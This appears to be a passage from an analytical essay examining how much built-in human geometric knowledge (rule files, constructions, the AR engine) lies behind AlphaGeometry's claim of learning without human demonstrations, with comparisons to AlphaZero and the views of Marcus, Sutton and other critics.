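Some of the translations may have made the problems easier. In Problem 5 of 2005, contestants must show that a family of circles has a second common point. The mathematician Heather Macbeth pointed out in van Doorn's thread that the translation specifies which point it is. She also found two problems in which the translators had kept only one direction of an "if and only if". After adjusting for these and for some omitted problems, she put the score at about 21 out of 32, which she still found impressive.

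The last column of the table is mostly empty because the published experiments remove AR, the language model or a training stage, but never a single rule or construction. Testing r12 properly would require deleting it, generating new training data and training a new language model. Generating the original data took 7.2 million processor-hours. If HAGeo's engine is 24 times faster on random figures, as it was on the olympiad problems, generating the new data would take about 300,000. That is still a lot of computation, but it is no longer feasible only for the largest companies.

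### The case for the claim

A theorem is different from a demonstration of how to use it. Rule r12, for example, relates two ratios but doesn't show which problems need it or what to do after applying it. Students who know every theorem in the rule file can still fail at olympiad problems. They usually improve by studying worked solutions, but AlphaGeometry's language model was trained without any solutions written by people.

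The engine has less need of skill in choosing which rule to apply, because it applies every rule wherever the premises hold. The claim is strongest for choosing auxiliary points, which does require skill. Earlier programs chose these points using templates, which Trinh and colleagues describe as limited to the human experience that people can write down as fixed rules. AlphaGeometry learned to choose them from synthetic proofs and solved 25 problems, compared with 18 for the same engine with templates.

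The written rules are also public. They apply to any figure, and none refers to a test problem. Outsiders can check them, though their objections are sometimes mistaken. The person who started *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* called r03 and r13 wrong, then accepted two days later that they had misread the angle predicate. The intrinsic rules are public too, but finding them took much more work.

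Trinh and colleagues' remark about AlphaGeometry's "much lower-level toolkit" also supports the claim. They present the toolkit as a weakness that limits the synthetic data, the test results and the readability of the proofs. A team that wanted to fill the engine with olympiad techniques would have had obvious things to add, such as inversion and more named theorems. However, they are comparing the toolkit with what trained contestants use, and it is still rich compared with Hilbert's or Tarski's axioms.

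### The case that the title misleads

In mathematics, "demonstration" is also an old word for a proof, and many of the paper's readers were mathematicians. The engine includes r12 because people proved it, and Euclid's proof is a human demonstration in that sense. AlphaGeometry never trained on the text of Euclid's proof, but it uses the result every time it applies the rule. The title is therefore true in the machine-learning sense of "demonstration" but doubtful in the mathematical sense.

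Bordg describes the rules as "curated deductive shortcuts" that capture expert-level knowledge, and stresses that the system neither derives nor verifies them. The original paper doesn't list the rules, so a reader would struggle to tell how many there are.

PicoBlog's *Is AlphaGeometry a dead end?* describes assuming that the program would learn all the standard constructions of a school course by itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from its rules. The writer then found the list of constructions and concluded that the system "cheats". That word is too strong, because the paper prints the list in full, but the writer's disappointment shows that "without human demonstrations" can lead an informed reader to expect a program that learns the constructions itself.

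The list also limits what the language model could learn. In van Doorn's thread, a participant called Ning DY asked whether the model had ever added a point in a way that went beyond the preset actions and their direct combinations, but nobody there replied. By design, the model has to write its suggestions in the construction language. It learned without human examples how to choose from the entries people had written, and it can combine them in new ways, but it cannot create a new kind of entry.

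These objections concern what the title leaves out. They don't show that the team trained on human proofs, and the one known exception involving human problems, `3peq`, is tiny.

### AlphaZero and the rules of Go

The natural comparison is with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* presents AlphaGeometry and AlphaZero as products of the same "DeepMind playbook". In both cases, a program generates its own examples and a neural network learns from them.

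AlphaZero's developers were more explicit about what they had built in. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, claim "no domain knowledge except the game rules" and then list five ways in which such knowledge enters:

- The network's inputs and outputs match the grid of the board.
- The search uses the exact rules to simulate moves and score finished games.
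- The rules also determine how the network represents special cases such as castling.
- The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration.
- Chess and shogi games that run far beyond the usual length count as draws.

A similar list for AlphaGeometry would have to include the 43 rules, the encoding behind AR, the intrinsic rules and the facts in each construction.

The comparison fails because "rules" means different things in the two cases. The rules of Go define the game, so changing how stones are captured produces a different game. Deleting r12, the bisector theorem, from `rules.txt` removes a quick way for the engine to use the theorem but doesn't change Euclidean geometry.

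The closest thing to r12 in Go is the fact, which every beginner learns, that a group of stones around two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe as long as its owner leaves them empty. This follows from the rule for capturing, and AlphaZero had to discover it through play. Chess has an even closer parallel, the endgame tablebase, which stores the best moves for every position with up to six or seven pieces. Like r12, it is exact, follows from the rules and saves a long search. Strong chess programs such as Stockfish used tablebases, but Silver and colleagues left them out of AlphaZero.

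AlphaZero also did without some knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had used, which is that a Go board looks the same after a rotation or reflection. It still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of removing the symmetry, but it does show that the result was possible without it. Nobody has tested AlphaGeometry's rules in a comparable way.

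A geometry program built like AlphaZero would start with a short list of axioms and a way to check proofs, and discover everything else itself. AlphaProof's starting assumptions are closer to this than AlphaGeometry's, but its training is less like AlphaZero's.

### Marcus and Sutton on built-in knowledge

Even AlphaZero's claim to have started from nothing met with an objection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made it in a paper on *innateness*, meaning whatever a mind or program has before it learns. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four things:

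cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a.

Marcus argues that AlphaZero and its predecessors fail this test because their programmers supplied both the tree search that explores possible moves and convolution, a network structure that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. He contrasts them with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which started without game rules or tree search. He suspected that the Atari program would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo's extra structure explained part of its strength. This was a guess, because DeepMind had not published results for the Atari program on Go.

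The formula is useful for stating AlphaGeometry's claim precisely. The algorithms a include the forward search and Gaussian elimination, and the representations r include predicates, full angles and logarithms. The knowledge k includes the rules and the facts in the constructions. "Without human demonstrations" is a claim only about the experience e. The engine produced e by running a on figures described in r, using k, so human knowledge shaped AlphaGeometry's experience even though that experience included no human proofs.

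Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge from AlphaZero than it claimed, but he is less certain that built-in knowledge helps in general. AlphaGeometry provides better evidence that built-in knowledge helps, at least in geometry. AR doubles the number of olympiad problems that the engine solves alone, whereas Marcus had only a guess about the Atari program.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes the opposing position in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in what they knew, which helped at first and satisfied them. Progress then stalled, and methods that used far more computation for search and learning overtook theirs. He wants programs "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". AlphaGeometry contains r12, which is a human discovery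 of this kind.

Sutton is predicting which methods will work best in the long run. If he is right, later programs won't need the rule file, but that wouldn't make the AlphaGeometry paper's title any more accurate. Some results in geometry fit his prediction, such as the success of random points with a fast engine and of general language models at the 2025 olympiad. But both still drew on human mathematics, so neither result shows a program reaching olympiad level from computation alone.

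Sutton and Marcus disagree less about what is in a program than about what researchers should do next. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which Marcus counts as built-in knowledge. Marcus has since kept to his view, and in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* he and Belle argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need".

### What critics wrote about AlphaGeometry

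Despite that history, Marcus welcomed AlphaGeometry with its hand-built engine. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) praises DeepMind for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, as he had long recommended. He objects, however, that people translated the olympiad problems into formal language, which he calls "a kind of cheat". PicoBlog makes the same accusation, but about the constructions.

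In *AlphaGeometry2*, an essay on the successor program, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Marcus (2025) describe the core of both versions as the kind of symbolic prover that people have been building since the late 1950s. They contrast the program's collection of specialised modules, several of them coded by hand, with AlphaZero's single learning architecture. They consider the modular design a strength, but they object to the suggestion that the program has mastered geometry, because its language cannot express many problems that good school students solve easily.

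Critics who regard the symbolic prover as the core of the system illustrate how it works with the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. They describe the system as deriving the theorem with axioms and reasoning from school geometry. However, the released engine includes the theorem as rule r13 and can cite it in one step. If these critics can overlook this, other readers are unlikely to notice it.

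PicoBlog proposes testing the program by giving it only the axioms, letting it invent its own constructions, and seeing whether it rediscovers the Euler characteristic. For a flat figure made of polygons without holes, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of polygons is always 1. For example, a square with one diagonal has 4 corners, 5 edges and 2 triangles, and 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. AlphaGeometry would fail this test, but mainly because its language has no way to count corners or edges. A better test of whether it can replace its built-in theorems would be to give it only the axioms and see whether it finds r12. Harmonic's Yuclid has done a small part of this by turning theorems it proved into new rules.

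### Taking the method to another field

Trinh and colleagues present AlphaGeometry as a "general guiding framework" for fields of mathematics with little training data. Trinh and colleagues name four ingredients that a new field would need:

1. an implementation of the field's objects and definitions
2. a sampler that produces random premises
3. a symbolic engine that works with those objects
4. a traceback procedure for the engine

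The AlphaGeometry paper warns that formal versions of combinatorics are still too immature to support the definitions and the sampler, and that building a powerful engine and its traceback "requires deep domain expertise". By this account, people have to supply the knowledge again for each field. Only the procedure that turns an engine into training data carries over.

They illustrate the idea with Problem 2 of the 1964 olympiad, an inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle:

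a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

A standard proof introduces three new positive numbers x, y and z, with a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. After expansion, the inequality becomes

6xyz ≤ x²y + x²z + y²x + y²z + z²x + z²y

The six terms on the right have the geometric mean xyz, and an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so the inequality holds. The numbers x, y and z play the same role as auxiliary points, since the problem doesn't mention them and introducing them makes the proof easy. A language model could learn to suggest such substitutions, but someone would have to write the theorem about means into the engine as a rule, along with the algebra for expanding and comparing expressions.

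In van Doorn's thread, Jason Rute listed similar conditions. One, which depends on the mathematics itself, is that solutions have to contain extra information that is useful in the proof, unnecessary for stating the problem and easy for a program to identify. His example from another field is integration. Differentiating x sin x gives sin x + x cos x, so a program that starts with random functions can produce integration problems together with their answers. Checking an answer only requires differentiation, which takes a short list of rules. The method therefore requires much more human knowledge in some fields than in others, and geometry is one of the more demanding cases.

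Bordg points out that advanced mathematics constantly has to state that some object exists, which rules in the engine's form cannot do. He proposes a broader logic in which the vocabulary can change from field to field while the same proof of soundness still applies. This would make the results easier to trust, but the system would still need a source for each field's theorems.

To move AlphaZero from Go to chess, its developers supplied new rules and a new board format. The learning algorithm and nearly all its settings stayed the same, but the network had to train again from scratch. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. So neither AlphaZero nor AlphaGeometry transfers what it has learned to a new field, but adapting AlphaGeometry takes much more human expertise.

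### Knowledge of geometry and knowledge of the world

AlphaGeometry contains a great deal of human knowledge in the sense of knowledge that people produced, but almost none in the sense of knowledge about people and the world they live in. Its language model has a vocabulary of 757 tokens and was trained only on synthetic theorems and proofs, so it has no information about history, physics or human behaviour and cannot process an olympiad problem written in English.

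AlphaGeometry is therefore good evidence that a program can reach a high level in one formal field without learning from text about the world. The AlphaGeometry2 experiments strengthen this evidence, because starting from a model already trained on mathematical text did not improve the score. The synthetic proofs and the engine seem to have made whatever that model learned from human writing unnecessary for these problems.

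The evidence covers only the work done inside the formal language. People chose the problems and translated them into that language, and later Gemini, a general language model, did some of the translating. This work required an understanding of ordinary language, including what a problem leaves unsaid. The case also does not show that a prover without world knowledge can do without human expertise in its own field, since AlphaGeometry depended on such expertise throughout.

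The two kinds of knowledge are also hard to separate completely. The list of constructions includes the centroid and the nine-point circle because generations of geometers found them interesting. A model trained on figures from that list therefore learns from examples that reflect those geometers' taste, even though it learns nothing explicit about geometers.
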